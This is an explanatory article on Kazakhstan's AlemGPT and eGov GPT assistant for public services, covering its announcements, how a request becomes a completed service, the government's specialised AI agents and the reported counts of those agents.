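# AlemGPT: Kazakhstan's AI assistant for public services

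## The January 2026 announcement and the online services behind it

AlemGPT is an artificial intelligence system for public services in Kazakhstan. The government wants people and companies to get these services by telling the system in ordinary words what they need. Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister who also heads the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, announced it at a government meeting in early January 2026. He said the ministry had developed the system and was already testing it, according to Tengrinews' *All public services to be moved to AlemGPT in Kazakhstan*.

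The central promise was "full-cycle" service, in which a single platform would take a request through to its result, such as an issued certificate. Madiyev said that "a citizen or a business does not need to switch between different services". Tengrinews read a slide from the meeting as a plan to replace menu navigation on eGov, the state's online portal, with a chat much like ChatGPT. Users would describe their situation, and the system would suggest suitable services and help with the online application.

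Most of this was still a plan in January. Press reports of the meeting establish little more than that the ministry was testing a platform. Neither Tengrinews nor El.kz, in *AI for public services* (2026), reported how many services the test version could complete, who was trying it or when the public would get access. The Tengrinews headline describes all public services moving to AlemGPT, but Madiyev, as quoted, gave no date for this and spoke of the "fully fledged AI assistant" as still to come. El.kz wrote that the assistant would later gain other abilities, such as taking a user's previous requests into account. It also wrote that the approach should reduce errors and repeat requests, but gave no figures from the tests.

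Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan tests AlemGPT AI platform for public services* lists points from Madiyev's report. It describes AlemGPT as "developed" and lists it separately from an AI assistant for citizens that eGov already had. The government's own account of the meeting, primeminister.kz's *Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence in Kazakhstan*, does not mention AlemGPT. According to that account, Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov wanted companies to take the prototypes they present through to real-world use, because the country lacked digital tools with broad practical application. He was talking about the technology industry in general, but AlemGPT was also a prototype, still in testing with no announced launch date.

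### eGov before the announcement

The portal was almost twenty years old by then. Kazakhstan's e-government programme goes back to a presidential decree of November 2004, and eGov.kz opened on 12 April 2006. At first people could only read there about public services and the agencies responsible for them. Online applications came next, then services with online payment. *Digitalization of Kazakhstan* (2026), eGov.kz's history for the portal's twentieth anniversary, describes the latest step as services that combine several procedures around one event in a person's life. A parent who registers a birth online, for example, can apply for benefits and a kindergarten place at the same time. The idea of starting from the citizen's situation is therefore older than AlemGPT, but with the chat, people could also describe situations for which nobody has built a combined service.

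According to eGov.kz, the first mobile app, mGov, came out in 2012 and its successor, eGov Mobile, on 2 October 2019. Biometric identification followed in 2020, when pandemic restrictions made the portal the main channel between citizens and the state. In 2025 people obtained more than 54 million services through eGov Mobile, roughly half of the app's total of about 111 million from its launch to April 2026.

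A state company, National Information Technologies JSC (NITEC), operates the portal and the e-government infrastructure behind it. People can also apply for documents and services in person at state offices called Public Service Centres. Under the January plans, officials wanted to turn these offices into digital spaces resembling Apple Stores, where staff would help visitors with digital tasks instead of paperwork.

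Kazakhstan has more than 1,300 public services, and officials say about nine in ten are available online. The exact figure varies between sources, but the differences are too small to matter much. Madiyev earlier reported 92 per cent, according to primeminister.kz's *Innovations in public services*. The figure was 91 per cent in January 2026 and "around 90%" in the anniversary article in April. In late May, *This country's AI-driven government overhaul is starting to pay off* (Marabai, 2026) gave 93 per cent, though this Euronews article carries a partnership label and so counts as sponsored.

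The percentage is a share of the catalogue, so a service that ten people use in a year counts as much as one that a million use. Officials also have a figure that takes use into account. Of the 341 million services that the state provided in 2024, it delivered 91 per cent electronically. But this figure covers only services that people received, and neither figure includes people who looked for the right form, failed to find it and gave up.

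### Why an online service can still be hard to use

Pokidaev (2026) explains in *AI E-Government in Kazakhstan Expands Into Jobs and Benefits* that digitising a service used to mean letting citizens fill in the required form online instead of travelling to a Public Service Centre. Madiyev told a government meeting in August 2026 that people still had to work out for themselves which agency to approach, which form to fill in and which certificates to collect, as Tastanova (2026) reported in *Незримый ассистент* ("The Invisible Assistant") for the newspaper *Vremya*.

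Azamat Baimen, NITEC's managing director for marketing and strategy, told Marabai that citizens face more than 400 services across 20 systems, and businesses face 600 services across more than 10. Each service may involve a chain of requests, because one application can need a document that only another system supplies. Someone who has moved house has to work out the official name of the procedure they need, then find the system that handles it, before they can reach a form.

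The figures add up to about 1,000 services, but the usual total is more than 1,300, and Baimen did not account for the rest. They also measure how scattered the services are, which is only a rough guide to how hard they are to use. Someone who only needs a new identity card will never use most of the 20 systems. The share of applications that people abandon or officials reject would be much better evidence, but Baimen did not give it.

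There is some anecdotal evidence from users. In August 2026 the ministry launched a redesigned portal, eGov 3.0, and many people complained about its small type and unfamiliar arrangement of sections, according to Nasha Gazeta's *Не думал, что будут хвалить старый eGov* (2026) ("I didn't think they would praise the old eGov"). Rostislav Konyashkin, the first vice-minister, promised to take the criticism into account. Regular users had presumably learned where things were on the old site and had to learn again after the redesign. A chat has the advantage of having no sections to memorise, but if the system picks the wrong service, a user who never saw the alternatives is less likely to notice than one who chose from a menu.

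### Language models, agents and platforms

AlemGPT is only partly comparable to ChatGPT. In a February 2026 reply to written questions from El.kz, the ministry described AlemGPT as a multi-agent platform and "not a chatbot in the conventional sense", as summarised in El.kz's *AlemGPT and national language models* (2026). An example from Dmitry Mun, then vice-minister in the same ministry, covers the three terms needed to follow the distinction. In his example, a parent wants to move a child to another school.

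A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that interprets and produces language. Given the sentence "we've moved, and my son needs a school nearby", it can recognise a request for a school transfer. On its own it can only reply with text, such as an explanation of how transfers work.

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps, such as looking up a record or filling in a form. El.kz's *How 50 AI agents to transform the lives of Kazakhstanis by 2027* (2026) reports the version Mun gave at a forum in Shymkent, in which the parent says the request aloud. The agent then selects the options, retrieves the data it needs and asks the parent to confirm the transfer with a biometric check.

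A multi-agent platform is a system in which several agents with different tasks work on users' requests. One agent might deal with the school while another registers the family's new address. (Mun did not say how AlemGPT would divide this particular job; the split is only an illustration.)

These levels are easy to confuse, partly because the largest of the country's national models has a similar name, AlemLLM. The ministry defines AlemGPT as a platform with a language model as one of its parts, but the El.kz article that reports this definition goes on to call AlemGPT a national language model.

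### From eGov AI to AlemGPT and eGov GPT

The project's predecessor was called eGov AI. Bagdat Mussin, then minister of digital development, announced it in February 2024 as a Kazakh counterpart to ChatGPT for government services, according to *Kazakhstan Plans to Introduce Artificial Intelligence into Government Services* (2024) by Nazarbayev University (NU) in Astana. The university was developing a similar chat system on Kazakh technology. Staff at Public Service Centres tested an early version of the government's assistant. Mun, quoted by Astana Hub, said they asked it hundreds of questions every day to find the areas where it did badly.

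By December 2025, a month before the AlemGPT announcement, eGov AI was a "personal assistant" for questions about public services, according to *Национальная Платформа ИИ* ("National AI Platform"), a set of slides on the website of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. More than 700,000 people had received notifications as part of a wider trial. NITEC's *National Artificial Intelligence Platform* page lists "E-Gov AI" as a live product that lets people describe their situation and then routes them to the right service. This is already close to what the January slide describes, except that AlemGPT was supposed to carry the application through to a result.

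Then the names start to overlap. In order of date, the record for 2026 runs as follows:

- In early spring Mun presented AlemGPT at the Shymkent forum as a platform covering 35 public services, according to primeminister.kz's *Digital Qazaqstan 2026* (2026). Mun spoke of its voice service in the future tense, and of the AI consultant in eGov Mobile as a separate tool that people were already using.
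- On 13 April the portal's anniversary article had AlemGPT "currently being tested", and named eGov AI beside it.
- Also in April, the government launched an assistant called eGov GPT. It selects and processes a service from a written description of the user's situation, according to primeminister.kz's *All State Bodies of Kazakhstan Transferred to Unified QazTech Development Platform*.
- In late May Marabai wrote that Kazakhstan had launched AlemGPT. Baimen, speaking for the company that operates eGov, used that name too.
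- In August Pokidaev described eGov GPT as a system that the government "was testing earlier this year". The same month eGov AI still had its own place in Mun's slides *Digital Qazaqstan* (2026). Mun had by then become chief executive of an organisation called Q.AI.
- On 6 October Madiyev said that terminals in the new digital service offices run eGov GPT, as Astana TV's *Жыл соңына дейін eGov GPT арқылы 150-ге жуық қызмет қолжетімді болады* (2026) ("About 150 services will be available through eGov GPT by the end of the year") reports.
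- On 23 October the ministry wrote that "alem.gpt" was at the heart of a self-service centre it had shown to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The announcement is in GOV.KZ's *NVIDIA Founder and CEO Visits Astana for the First Time* (2026).

No official statement that AlemGPT became eGov GPT is known, but matching descriptions suggest fairly strongly that it did. Both are described as a system that lets people explain their situation in plain words, then finds the service and handles the application. AlemGPT was in testing until at least mid-April, and eGov GPT opened to the public that month. In October, officials used both names for the assistant in the same kind of self-service office.

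A simple renaming would explain most of this, except that the ministry was still using "alem.gpt" half a year after the launch, perhaps out of habit. *Alem* is Kazakh for "world", and the state has also used the name for its AI centre in Astana, alem.ai, and the supercomputer Alem.Cloud. AlemGPT may instead be the underlying platform and eGov GPT the product that the public sees. The El.kz article on the ministry's February reply supports this explanation by describing AlemGPT as the foundation for AI assistants within eGov. El.kz's *From experiment to tool* likewise described AlemGPT as becoming an integral part of the eGov ecosystem.

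Either way, a promise made under one name is weak evidence about a product launched under the other. Mun's example of a school transfer by voice shows what the ministry wanted AlemGPT to do in April 2026, but not whether eGov GPT can do it. The test results for eGov AI call for even more caution, because they come from an assistant that answered questions and did not have to complete any tasks.

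## How a typed request becomes a finished service

An assistant for public services can explain a procedure, prepare an application or, at the highest level, complete the service. If a parent wants to move a child to another school, the most basic assistant explains that the service exists, where to find it and what it requires. A more capable one fills in the application for the parent to check and send. At the highest level, the parent describes the situation and approves a draft, and the system submits the application and returns the outcome.

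eGov AI began with explanations. In August 2025 it appeared beside the search bar in eGov Mobile as a chat that answered questions about public services in plain language, according to eGov.kz's *New version of the eGov Mobile application is now available* (2025). By April 2026 a government review on primeminister.kz described it as a system that "prepares documents or gives a consultation". The "or" leaves a lot of room. An assistant that prepares one kind of document and only talks about everything else would fit that description.

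Officials claim the highest level for eGov GPT. According to Tastanova, Madiyev told the August government meeting that it would identify the service, prepare the application and carry the matter through to a result. In a more modest official description, cited by Pokidaev, the system finds the right service and helps the user complete it online. In a late-November opinion article, *Kazakhstan Should Test eGov GPT in Kazakh and Russian* (2026), Ahn credits the system with preparing applications.

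The best evidence that the assistant completes requests is a count of delivered services. Konyashkin said on 26 August that people could already obtain 50 services in the chat, and *Kazakhstan Makes 50 Government Services Available Through eGov GPT* (Birbayeva, 2026) reports that more than 20,000 services had been delivered this way. The article does not explain how the ministry counts them, so the total might include cases where the chat sends the user to an ordinary eGov page for the last steps. The assistant probably completes some services, but it is unclear whether it completes all 50.

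It is also hard to say which services these are, because press accounts give only their number, 50 in August and 51 in October. In May Marabai listed childbirth, changes in family status and applications for social benefits as "life events" that AlemGPT already covered. Madiyev's two examples in August were registering an address and a child starting school. *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, is more specific about Ukraine's own assistant, naming income certificates, residency certificates and the payment of traffic fines. Those are easier cases than a school transfer, because the state already holds the record or knows the sum owed, and nobody has to make a judgement.

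### The steps from request to result

Officials have described the process only briefly. Madiyev gave an outline, and Mun's school example for AlemGPT added the choice of options, the retrieval of data and the user's confirmation. In January El.kz wrote that AlemGPT would also help users fill in the required data and check that their actions were correct. These accounts don't cover how the assistant finds out what it still needs to know, or what happens between the user's confirmation and the result.

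The last column of the table gives the name that officials or the press used for each step. "Reconstructed" marks a step inferred from how such systems generally work.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can go wrong | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the situation | Typed or spoken words | Text for the language model | Speech recognition mishears a name or an address | eGov GPT |
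| Identify the service | The text and the catalogue of services | One service, or a short list | The system picks a similar service, or the right one is not in the chat yet | eGov GPT |
| Ask for what is missing | The fields the form requires, minus what the user has said | The user's answers | The system guesses when it should ask | Reconstructed |
| Fetch records | The user's identity and the fields still empty | Data from state databases | The record is out of date, or a database does not respond | AlemGPT |
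| Fill in the application | Answers and records | A draft | A correct value lands in the wrong field, or the model invents one | eGov GPT |
| Ask for confirmation | The draft | The user's approval | The user approves without reading | AlemGPT |
| Submit | The approved application | A receipt from the agency's system | The agency's system rejects the application, or receives it twice | Reconstructed |
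| Return the result | The agency's decision | A document, a decision or a refusal | The chat reports "done" when the application is only submitted | eGov GPT for the outcome; mechanism reconstructed |

In systems of this kind, the language model usually turns the user's words into a structured record, with a code for the service and a value for each field it could fill. Ordinary software holds the form, compares the record with the required fields and has the model ask the user for anything missing. The work is split this way because a language model can produce a plausible value for a field the user never mentioned, and a fixed rule can block any value that came from neither the user nor a database. Whether eGov GPT works this way is not public. If specialised agents share the work, each could follow the same pattern.

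### Moving a child to another school

Since August 2024, parents in Kazakhstan have been able to transfer a child between schools online without AI. *Online transfer of children between schools available via eGov.kz* (eGov.kz, 2024) describes the procedure. The parent signs in, opens "Education", then "Secondary Education", and selects "Acceptance of documents for transferring children between schools". The parent then fills in the required fields, adds a digital signature and later finds the result in a personal account. An assistant has to get to the same application from a sentence such as "we've moved, and my son needs a school nearby".

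In Mun's version, the parent says this aloud, but voice input was still being planned in April. By November, according to Ahn, visitors to the new digital offices could type or speak to eGov GPT in Kazakh or Russian.

The assistant then has to find the right service and distinguish it from a similar one in the catalogue. School enrolment and school transfer are separate services with different forms. "My daughter is starting at a new school in September" could mean either, though she probably needs enrolment if she is six and a transfer if she is eleven. The assistant can find out by asking whether she already attends a school, or by looking up her record if it has access to one. Without that check, it could start the wrong application, which would be useless even if every later step went perfectly.

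The parent still has to supply other details for the form, such as which of two sons is moving. The portal shows each school's language of instruction, but a family that speaks Russian at home may or may not want a Kazakh-language school. eGov.kz also lets parents choose a school outside their district, and no database records why they might prefer one. Mun said that the agent would "select the options", which could mean that it narrows the list or that it makes the choice, and the difference is large for something like a school.

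The address is the easiest detail to get wrong without anyone noticing. The portal searches for schools based on the parent's registered address, and a family that moved last week may still be registered at the old flat. The system would then fetch a valid record and offer real schools near the old address as "nearby". A careful assistant would compare the record with what the parent said ("we've moved") and ask whether the family has registered the new address. If not, it might suggest doing that first. Madiyev has given address registration as an example of what eGov GPT can handle, so in principle the assistant could do both jobs in order, but officials have not described it linking two services like this.

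Filling in the application is probably the least impressive part, because much of it was already automatic. eGov Mobile copies personal data from the user's account into forms, according to its App Store page. Under the 2024 procedure, parents also no longer have to supply deregistration certificates or move the child's personal file. For a school transfer, a chat mostly helps at the beginning, by saving the parent from having to find the right menu and the service's official name.

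In Mun's version, the parent then confirms with a biometric check instead of the digital signature the portal asks for. Either method can show who approved the application, but not that the person read it. A good confirmation screen would name the child, the school and the language of instruction in large type. Mun did not describe what the parent would see.

Submission is a technical step, and there is some reason to be optimistic about it. According to primeminister.kz, Madiyev said in August that the first-grade enrollment service, which the government had rebuilt on QazTech, was in its second month without a failure and had processed more than 365,000 applications. Transfers use a different service, and the figure doesn't show whether the applications were correct, but this record suggests that a busy education service can receive applications reliably.

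The result may arrive after the chat ends. For enrolment, GOV.KZ's *Receipt of documents and enrollment* tells parents to expect a notice about the status of their request in their personal account "within the stated period". A transfer presumably works similarly, since the new school needs to have a place. So the assistant should be able to tell a parent whether it has only sent the application or the school has already accepted or refused the child. In August, Prime Minister Bektenov told the ministry to list the services that could move to instant delivery within the year, using the criminal record certificate as a model, according to *Year of Digitalization and AI, Implementation of the Digital Qazaqstan Strategy* (2026) on primeminister.kz. The order implies that many services still involve a wait.

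### A lost identity card, in Kazakh and Russian

Many people in Kazakhstan switch between Kazakh and Russian within a sentence. Konyashkin has said that eGov GPT understands such mixed phrasing, and Ahn proposes a test case in which a resident asks, partly in each language, how to replace a lost identity card. Ahn does not give the wording, so the sentence below is invented, and the analysis is a reconstruction of what a careful assistant would need to do.

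Suppose the resident types *Куәлігімді жоғалтып алдым, как восстановить?* The first half is Kazakh for "I've lost my *kuälik*", and the second is Russian for "how do I get it back?" A modern language model can easily handle the mixed grammar, but the noun is ambiguous. *Kuälik* on its own usually means an identity card, though the word also appears in the Kazakh names for a driving licence and a birth certificate. Translating the whole sentence into Kazakh or Russian doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the Russian word *удостоверение* also covers both identity cards and driving licences. The assistant has to ask which document the person lost, or state its assumption ("your identity card?") and wait for confirmation.

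Requests that mix Kazakh and Russian are harder to handle when spoken. A speech recogniser set up for Kazakh may transcribe the Russian part as Kazakh-sounding nonsense, which then goes to the language model. When the transcript makes little sense, asking the user to repeat the request is safer than choosing the most likely service.

The request is also a how-to question, so the resident may want a new card today or may only want to know the cost and waiting time while still looking for the old one. An assistant built to complete services could easily open an application too soon. It would do better to explain the process briefly and then ask whether to start an application.

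The system next has to establish whose card was lost. People often handle paperwork for elderly parents, so "we lost the card" may come from a daughter using her own account. If the system fills in the form from the account, as eGov Mobile does with personal data, it will prepare a replacement for the daughter instead of her parent. The draft would look correct, though she might well notice her own name if she reads it.

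Digital documents in Kazakhstan take their photo from a state database, and people can change it only when the state reissues their identity card, according to eGov.kz's *FAQ*. Replacing a lost card may therefore be a rare chance to update an old photo, but a resident who doesn't know the rule won't ask about it. Having a new photo taken may also require a visit to an office.

The assistant should hand the case to a consultant if the resident cannot pass the identity check. It should not look for a way around the check, because someone who has found or stolen a card could tell the same story. It should also hand over when the records conflict, when the applicant is acting for someone else without clear authority, or when two rounds of questions have not settled what the person needs. The handover should include the conversation and the draft so that the resident does not have to start again.

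How well this works depends a lot on where the resident is. In the new digital offices, 70 per cent of the floor is for self-service and consultants work in a fifth of the space, so help is nearby. Someone using the app at home has no consultant at hand, and officials do not explain in their published descriptions of eGov GPT when it transfers a user to a person. This omission will matter more as the system grows. Madiyev wants it to become "a universal AI assistant for all matters" between citizens and the state, as Abuova (2026) reports in *eGov GPT Expansion Advances Kazakhstan's Digital Government Push*. In January, El.kz had already identified unusual cases and complicated life situations as an important test for AlemGPT.

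If the request succeeds, the result is a plastic card, which can't be delivered through a chat. The authorities plan to let people apply for identity cards, passports and driving licences at terminals and collect them from parcel lockers, including at weekends, according to Pokidaev. The lockers will need a way to verify people who have no identity card to show.

### Why small errors add up

A request finishes correctly only if every step goes right. Suppose that a request has four steps: identifying the service, collecting the missing details, fetching the records and filling in the form. Suppose also that each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time and that failures at one step have nothing to do with failures at another. The chance that all four succeed is then

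0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

or about 81 per cent. Nearly one request in five goes wrong somewhere, although each step looks good when tested alone. With all eight steps in the table, the figure falls to about 66 per cent. To get 95 per cent of requests right over eight steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.4 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple. It is an illustration and not a measurement of eGov GPT, whose real rate could be much better or worse.

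The 81 per cent figure also assumes that failures at the four steps are independent. It is near the bottom of the possible range, which runs from 80 per cent, if each step fails on a different 5 per cent of requests, to 95 per cent, if the same 5 per cent fail at every step. Real failures probably cluster to some degree, because a sentence that the model misreads at the start is likely to lead to the wrong questions and the wrong records too. The overall rate would then be better than 81 per cent, but the failures would repeatedly affect the same people, such as those who mix languages or have unusual family situations.

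If users spot half of the faulty drafts at the confirmation step and the system then corrects them, the share of correct requests in the four-step example rises from 81 to about 91 per cent. But users can only catch errors they can see, so a parent will probably notice the wrong child's name but is less likely to notice that the list of schools came from an old address.

The harm a mistake can do depends on how much the assistant does. Pokidaev contrasts a chatbot that suggests the wrong service with an algorithm that wrongly judges whether someone qualifies for a benefit. An assistant that suggests the wrong service and then applies for it falls between the two. A user who is only given bad advice may still notice the mistake on reaching the form, but if the assistant completes the service, an agency may already have the application by the time anyone notices. If the mistake is in a school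 transfer application, parents can withdraw it through eGov.kz.

Replacing the assumed 95 per cent with real numbers would take a record of where requests fail, step by step.

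## The specialised agents and the platform they are built on

One agent could handle a whole request, or several could share the work. Kazakhstan's government bodies build many of their agents on the National AI Platform, a shared environment of computers, language models and development tools. NITEC, which operates the platform, calls it "a factory for building AI assistants for government agencies".

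### From a proposal to a working agent

The factory comparison is a fair one, because agents go through roughly the same stages. A government body proposes a case, meaning a task it wants an agent to do, and sets it out in a document called a case passport. After approval, a team prepares a dataset, which might hold typical questions with correct answers or the regulations the agent has to follow. The team also gets access to the platform and its graphics processors, the chips on which language models run. Developers then build the agent, train it further, test it and put it into service. (Officials have published counts for most of these stages but no full description of the process, so the order is partly a reconstruction.)

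According to the December 2025 slides on the International Telecommunication Union's website, the ministry had approved 38 cases. Teams were preparing datasets for 3 agents, 20 had received access to the platform or its processors, and 11 agents were in development and further training. One more, eGov AI, was moving to a "service architecture", which probably means other systems would be able to use it.

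Those four groups add up to 35, and the slides do not account for the other three cases. The groups may overlap, since a team that is developing an agent presumably has access already. If the groups don't overlap, more than half of the approved cases had computing access but no agent in development yet. The slides give no count of finished agents, although they describe several tools that officials were already using.

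According to Mun's slides from August 2026, the platform offered agencies a tool for building agents, language models as a service and connections to more than 120 state databases. Agencies therefore don't need to buy chips or train their own models. They mainly need to know the task well and supply good data. Mun said the platform had over 20,000 users and that the number was growing by 20 per cent a month. Most of these users are presumably officials, because the platform runs inside the government's closed network.

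The new translation tool lets officials translate between Kazakh and Russian without the text leaving the closed network. They used to copy documents from protected machines to other computers and run them through translation websites, which risked leaks. According to Birbayeva, Konyashkin said in August that government employees may not use AI models that process data on servers abroad, so officials need domestic tools for this kind of work.

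Other agents write minutes from recordings of meetings, collect the instructions issued to each ministry, or merge regional reports on the social and political situation. The most ambitious internal agent looks for duplication and contradictions in regulations. It reviewed 357 regulatory acts in five fields, including construction and land use, and the slides list about 4,600 of their 7,466 requirements (62 per cent) as candidates for repeal, amendment or replacement. The slides do not give the share of its proposals that lawyers accepted, which would help show whether the regulations are in such a poor state or the agent flags far too much.

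### Petitions

The agent with the largest reported use handles petitions sent through e-Otinish, the state's online system for requests, applications and complaints to government bodies. It summarises each petition, assigns it a topic and drafts a reply from a shared knowledge base. It began operating on 19 May 2025 and by December had processed more than 34,000 petitions for four organisations, including the Government Office and NITEC itself.

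In August 2026 Mun reported over 1.2 million petitions and 16 government bodies, according to Kazpravda.kz's *Искусственный интеллект становится частью государственных услуг* ("Artificial intelligence is becoming part of public services") (2026). On 6 October Madiyev put the figure at more than 3.2 million, Astana TV reported.

The last jump is too large to take at face value. It implies two million petitions in about six and a half weeks, but e-Otinish received just over five million in all of 2025, an average of about 630,000 over the same length of time. Mun's figure may have been months old, or the ministry may have run older petitions through the system. The two men may also have meant different things by "processed", which could mean that the agent only assigned a petition a topic or that it drafted a full reply.

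*Конец отпискам?* (2026) ("An end to brush-off replies?"), in the Atyrau weekly *Ak Zhaiyk*, gives some support to the last explanation. Five days after Mun spoke, NITEC's managing director for AI, Alibek Sailanbayev, said much of the agent's work was still to come. It would find the relevant law, choose the government body and official, mark spam and draft a reply for a civil servant to check. Drafting was already one of its functions in December, so Sailanbayev may have been talking about a wider rollout.

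Sailanbayev expected the time needed to prepare a reply to fall from several hours to a few minutes. Officials presumably spend some of those hours typing and formatting, but they also use them to find out what happened in a particular case, and a draft based on general information can't include that. With only a few minutes per petition, they will be strongly tempted to approve a polite but irrelevant reply.

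The effect should vary with the type of petition. About 80 per cent are requests for information, applications and other everyday matters, and 5 to 7 per cent are complaints about government bodies, according to *Ak Zhaiyk*'s December 2026 report on eOtinish 2.0. A standard reply is what someone asking about opening hours wants, but for a complaint it may be a brush-off, despite the hope in the August headline that such replies would end.

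The new version also helps people write petitions. Users describe a problem in plain words, and an assistant helps compose the petition and suggests which body should receive it. They can correct the text and change the addressee before signing. The assistant also answers common questions immediately, using information that government bodies have checked, so some people won't need to file anything. Filed petitions still follow the legal procedure, which normally allows 15 working days for a reply. One AI system can now help write a petition and another can summarise it and draft the reply, with a person checking the output of each.

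### Law, tax and medicine

Qazaq Law answers questions in everyday language about Kazakhstan's legislation, explaining existing rules or, on request, proposing new ones. The December slides label it as based on GPT and show two examples. In the first, a user asks which rules govern driverless cars in Kazakhstan, and the agent replies that there are none. In the second, the user asks it to propose some, and it suggests rules for flying cars, according to the slide's caption. This is probably a mistake in the caption.

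Reported use grew from more than 5,000 uses in December 2025 to over 130,000 consultations in August 2026, which is substantial growth even if "uses" and "consultations" mean slightly different things. Neither figure measures the accuracy of the legal advice, which is hard for users to check. A careful user can look up an article of law that the agent quotes, but has nothing to look up when the agent answers "there are no rules on this". A wrong answer of that kind would be a serious mistake.

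Tax Helper does similar work for tax law. The government had adopted a new tax code, and officials expected many people to need it explained in simple language. By December 2025 the agent had received 1,196 pieces of user feedback, and the slides gave its accuracy as 60 per cent. No count of consultations is available. In April 2026 Mun still described legal and tax consultants as services the ministry was launching, but by August Kazpravda.kz listed them as operating.

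The doctor's assistant listens to a patient describing symptoms, turns the speech into a written record and produces a diagnosis automatically. Some reports call it the "AI Therapist" in English, a misleading translation of the Russian word *терапевт*, which means a general physician. According to the slides, it also makes appointments 30 per cent shorter, but they give no method for measuring this.

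In December 2025 the pilot was under way in Akmola Region, which surrounds Astana. El.kz reported in April 2026 that it included 38 clinics, and the number was the same in August, when Kazpravda.kz described the pilot as completed. The agent takes notes, which is tedious work that doctors would be glad to lose, and they can correct a bad transcript from memory. It also suggests diagnoses, however, and these may anchor the doctor's thinking before the examination is over. Judging these suggestions requires knowing how often doctors rejected them and how often they were right to do so, but officials have reported only the number of clinics.

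### What "multi-agent" means here

According to the available descriptions, the four agents work separately. For example, Qazaq Law does not pass a case to Tax Helper when a legal question turns out to be about tax. The ministry calls AlemGPT a multi-agent platform, but that term can describe either separate agents or agents that work together.

In one design, a coordinating agent receives the request, divides it into tasks, gives each task to a specialist agent and combines the results. For the family that has just moved, the coordinator would have one agent register the new address and, once that is done, have another use the address to apply for the school transfer. The parent would have one conversation. The handover is the hard part, because the second agent has only the information that the first agent or the coordinator passes on.

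The other design is a set of separate assistants behind one entrance. A menu or a simple routing program sends the parent to the school assistant, which deals only with schools. The parent then has to go back and ask for the address assistant, and may not have realised that the address should come first. This design is much easier to build and test, but the citizen still has to coordinate the steps.

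The statements about AlemGPT tend to suggest that it coordinates other agents. Madiyev promised in January that "the entire service delivery chain" would be built within one platform, according to Tengrinews. In April, El.kz described an ecosystem of 50 agents "led by" AlemGPT, although this is the outlet's wording and not a quotation from Mun. El.kz summarised the ministry's written reply in February as saying that AlemGPT analyses requests, interacts with government systems and processes applications, but a single agent with access to many databases could also do all of that.

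The existing agents appear to be separate assistants. Under an earlier plan reported by Astana Hub, people would choose among agents in eGov Mobile. The December slides show each agent with its own task and users, and no exchange between agents. Even Mun's school example mentions only one agent.

So the public documents support the second design as a description of what the government has built, and the first only as an ambition for AlemGPT. eGov GPT may have a coordinator that no one has publicly described. Ahn mentions that eGov GPT can call on several language models, but this doesn't establish whether it has a coordinator, because one agent can use several models and several agents can share one. An official example of a request passing between two named agents would be much better evidence.

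### One entrance for every agency

Ahn also reports that central government bodies may keep developing AI agents for the public only if those agents connect to eGov GPT, a rule that would affect either design. Ahn's opinion article is the only known source for this rule, and it does not say who issued it or when. The official summary of the 11 August government meeting lists the prime minister's instructions in some detail but does not include this one.

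The rule is still plausible, because the government had already taken two similar steps. In October 2025 Bektenov's Digital Headquarters moved to bring all government mobile services into eGov and Aitu, a domestic digital platform, according to kt.kz's *Kazakhstan to Merge All Government Mobile Services into eGov and Aitu* (2025). Since the beginning of 2026 a moratorium has also blocked new government information systems outside QazTech, which Abuova describes as a way to reduce duplication and set shared standards.

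The agents also risked duplicating one another. By December 2025 eGov AI alone had a general version, a Kazakh-language version and one built into GPT, and agencies were planning separate consultants for transport, subsidies, consumer rights and consular matters. If each had its own app, people would again need to know which agency deals with their problem, and AlemGPT was created mainly to remove that need. With one entrance, people can start in the same place every time, and developers need to build the identity check and the handover to a human consultant only once.

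Running every agent on eGov GPT creates a single point of failure. An outage there would cut people off from all of them at once, whereas if the tax authority and the transport ministry ran separate assistants, a fault in one would leave the other working. The ordinary eGov menus would still be available if the fault were in the chat and not in the underlying systems. The new digital offices are more exposed because their self-service terminals also run eGov GPT, so during an outage everyone there would have to turn to the consultants.

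Misrouted questions are probably a more common problem than complete outages. If eGov GPT mistakes a question about tax on an inherited flat for a request to register property, it makes no difference how good the tax agent is. The arrangement may also cause delays, since an agency with a useful agent has to wait until the connection is ready.

The rule's effect depends on what "connect" means. A link in the chat that opens an agency's own assistant might satisfy it, but the assistants would remain separate behind one entrance. If eGov GPT passed on the request and received the result, it would be close to a coordinator. eOtinish 2.0, an early case, went live in December 2026 with an assistant on its own home page, and *Ak Zhaiyk* mentions no link to eGov GPT. NITEC, which announced it, is a state company, so a rule for central government bodies may not apply.

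### How many agents there are

The number 50 recurs in official plans, but its meaning changes.

| When | Source | Number and meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Astana Hub | 50 agents planned by the end of 2026, with 12 ready or at an advanced stage |
| December 2025 | Platform slides | A "map of 50 AI agents" with 12 names on it, and 38 approved cases |
| April 2026 | El.kz | An ecosystem of more than 50 agents, which officials are creating under a strategy for 2026–2027 |
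| August 2026 | Mun's slides | "50+" agents in 2025 |
| August 2026 | Kazpravda.kz | More than 50 agents working on the platform, and 308 in development across the country |

The claim of more than 50 agents in 2025 is hard to reconcile with the slides from December of that year, when the ministry had approved only 38 cases and 11 agents were in development. Mun may have counted planned agents, or small internal ones that never needed a case passport. The August claim that more than 50 are at work is easier to believe, because eight months had passed and a builder tool makes simple agents easy to produce. But the total is less informative if many of the agents are simple, because an agent that formats one department's weekly report counts as much as the petition assistant.

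The original plan also aimed to help about 7 million citizens. Mun's slides give the same number for monthly users of the state's online services, so the target may describe the potential audience more than any estimate of demand. The later versions in the table dropped this target and kept the number of agents. NITEC's product page lists only three AI products as live (eGov AI, the translator and the tool for meeting minutes). A fourth, which makes videos with AI-generated presenters, is listed as "coming soon".

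## The language models and the computers that run them

The public assistant can use more than one language model. According to Ahn, Konyashkin has said that eGov GPT can use several, including AlemLLM, which he describes as the main national one. Some news coverage, such as El.kz's, instead calls AlemGPT itself a national language model.

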